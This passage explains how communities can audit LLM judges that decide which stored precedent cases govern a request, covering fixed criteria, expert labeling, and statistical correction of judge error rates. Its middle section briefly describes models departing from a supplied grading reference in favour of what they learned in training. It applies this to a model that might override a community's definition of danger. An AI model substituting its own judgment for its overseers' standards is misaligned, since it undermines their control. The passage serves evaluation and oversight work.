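The main objection to fixed criteria is that nobody can foresee every important feature. Suppose another parent makes the same request about a bullied 15-year-old, but mentions that the teenager has been writing to a helpline about violence at home. That fact should stop the system from helping, but the criteria don't cover it. All four answers are the same as before, so the system accepts C and helps the parent.

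The program judges had a related problem with unforeseen wording. For the query "what is cold bridging", every program searched for phrases such as "thermal bridge". One passage explained the idea by telling readers to think of anything in a wall that isn't insulation as a bridge. Human assessors and Sonnet gave it a 2, but the programs gave it a 0. Fixed rules sometimes did better than Sonnet. When the query asked for the name of a baby nurse, Sonnet gave a 2 to a passage about the meaning of the name Fatima, while the programs correctly gave it a 0.

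The risk would be lower if the list ended with an open question about whether anything else in the request could change the decision. The answer should only be able to send the request to a person, because if it could change the result directly, the model would again be giving an overall verdict.

The other part of the objection is that fixed criteria only shift the model's discretion to how it applies them. The model must still decide whether bullying is a specific danger and whether a 12-year-old is close enough to a teenager. Even a clear written standard may not settle such questions. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that models told to grade answers against a supplied reference often departed from it when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. The study covered factual questions, but a model that strongly favors privacy might similarly depart from a community's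 definition of danger.

Supporters of fixed criteria can reply that the criteria make discretion visible. For example, one topic asked for articles that mention places or guides for watching whales in California, and the generated program required an article to name Californian places at least half as often as places elsewhere. Nobody had asked for that threshold, but anyone who reads the code can find it, object to it and change it. If a judge applied a similar threshold without stating it, as judges often do with trade-offs, people would have nothing specific to contest.

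In the parent's case, a member of the community could see "danger: yes" in the record and argue that teasing at school isn't enough to count as danger. If others agree, they can change the definition for everyone. This works only if the recorded answers really determine the result, which is another reason to let software combine them. People also have to read the records. Agichtein and colleagues didn't test how well people can read and check their programs.

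### Auditing the judge

A community can measure how far its judge departs from its experts, whether the judge answers fixed questions or gives an overall verdict. The audit has four steps:

1. Fix the model version, the instructions and any combining rule. Then draw pairs of prompts and stored cases at random from everything the judge assesses, including the pairs it rejects.
2. Give each pair to at least two experts who haven't seen the judge's answers. They decide whether the stored case governs and settle disagreements by a procedure agreed in advance.
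3. Calculate the hit rate $h$, which is the share of governing pairs that the judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate $f$, which is the share of the other pairs that it accepts.
4. Run the judge on a larger set of pairs, note the share it accepts, and correct that share for the two kinds of error.

If the system uses fixed criteria, the experts should give their overall decision first and then answer the questions. The community can then distinguish two faults. If the judge's answers differ from the experts', the judge is misreading the texts or the definitions. If the experts' answers, when combined by the rule, contradict their overall decision, the rule is wrong or the list of criteria lacks a feature that matters to them.

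The correction in step 4 comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models. If a share $\pi$ of all pairs really govern, the judge accepts a share $h$ of those and a share $f$ of the rest. The share it reports is therefore

$$r = \pi h + (1 - \pi) f$$

and solving for $\pi$ gives

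$$\pi = \frac{r - f}{h - f}$$

For the judge in the earlier table of 100 pairs, $h$ is 80% and $f$ is 14 out of 80, or 17.5%. Suppose it then assesses 10,000 new pairs and accepts 30% of them. The corrected share is

$$\frac{0.30 - 0.175}{0.80 - 0.175} = \frac{0.125}{0.625} = 0.20$$

About 2,000 of the pairs govern, although the judge accepted 3,000.

### How precise the correction is

The hit rate in this example comes from only 20 pairs, so the corrected share is uncertain. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance, where $n$ is the number of pairs the judge assessed, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of governing and other pairs that the experts labeled:

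$$\frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \pi^2\,\dfrac{h(1-h)}{m_1}}{(h-f)^2}$$

With 10,000 assessed pairs and 100 labeled ones, the 95% interval runs from roughly 8% to 32%. The experts found 20 governing pairs in a random sample of 100, and their labels alone give a narrower interval of roughly 12% to 28%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on comparisons of chatbot answers and also found that none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone.

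The correction is therefore most useful when a community can reuse the error rates, for example to track the share of governing cases each month without labeling a new sample. The two error rates are also useful on their own.

Labeling equal numbers of accepted and rejected pairs, to get enough of both, can ruin the result. Suppose testers label 50 pairs that the judge accepted and 50 that it rejected. With the same judge, they would find about 27 governing pairs among the accepted ones and three among the rejected ones. The hit rate would appear to be 90% and the false-alarm rate 33%, and the corrected share would come out at about −5%. Testers who sample this way have to weight the pairs to restore the true proportions of acceptances and rejections before calculating the rates.

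### When the error rates change

Reusing the rates is safe only if they stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction for a task rather like matching cases, in which GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs labeled by people, GPT-5.4 recognized 87% of the similar ones and wrongly called 3% of the others similar. The paper applied these rates to 65,704 pairs and acknowledges that this assumes the same error rates throughout.

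The assumption can fail badly. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used one set of error rates to compare two models' answers to biology questions. The first model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the corrected estimate put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much better at assessing one model's answers than the other's. Errors like this grow as $h - f$ shrinks, because the formula divides by it.

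An audit should therefore measure the judge's error rate separately for each verdict among the stored cases. If the judge wrongly accepts 10% of the irrelevant cases in which the community helped and 25% of those in which it declined, the overall rate for equal numbers of each is still 17.5%, but the votes lean toward refusal.

The correction also fails when a judge accepts nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied judges that check automated transactions, points out that a reported rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate without independent human labels. If a relevance judge finds no governing cases for a whole class of prompts, people have to examine a sample of its rejections.

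### Which picks to send to people

The corrected share applies to the total and doesn't show which individual decisions are wrong. Of the 3,000 accepted pairs in the example, about 1,400 don't govern, and about 400 governing pairs are among the 7,000 rejected. If people check decisions at random, they will find errors in nearly half of the acceptances but only about one in 18 of the rejections.

People should first check the picks that could change the response. The software can find these by removing each accepted case in turn and counting the votes again. One bad precedent makes no difference if four accepted cases all have the verdict "declined", but if the judge accepts only C and D for the parent's request, a mistake about either one decides the response.

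The next priority is uncertain picks, such as those where a feature is "not stated" or the answer changes when the judge repeats the task. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimated error rates separately for groups of items on which the judge was more or less confident. One of their methods for allocating human labels gave more to the uncertain groups. Their estimates had up to about 30% less squared error than the best alternative. That improvement was in totals, and confidence helps in choosing individual picks to check only if the judge's low confidence predicts errors.

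People also need to review a random sample of the remaining picks, both accepted and rejected, because a confident judge may repeat a mistake that the other checks would all miss. The community can use this sample to update the hit rate and false-alarm rate, as long as it keeps these labels separate from the labels for picks it reviewed because they looked doubtful.
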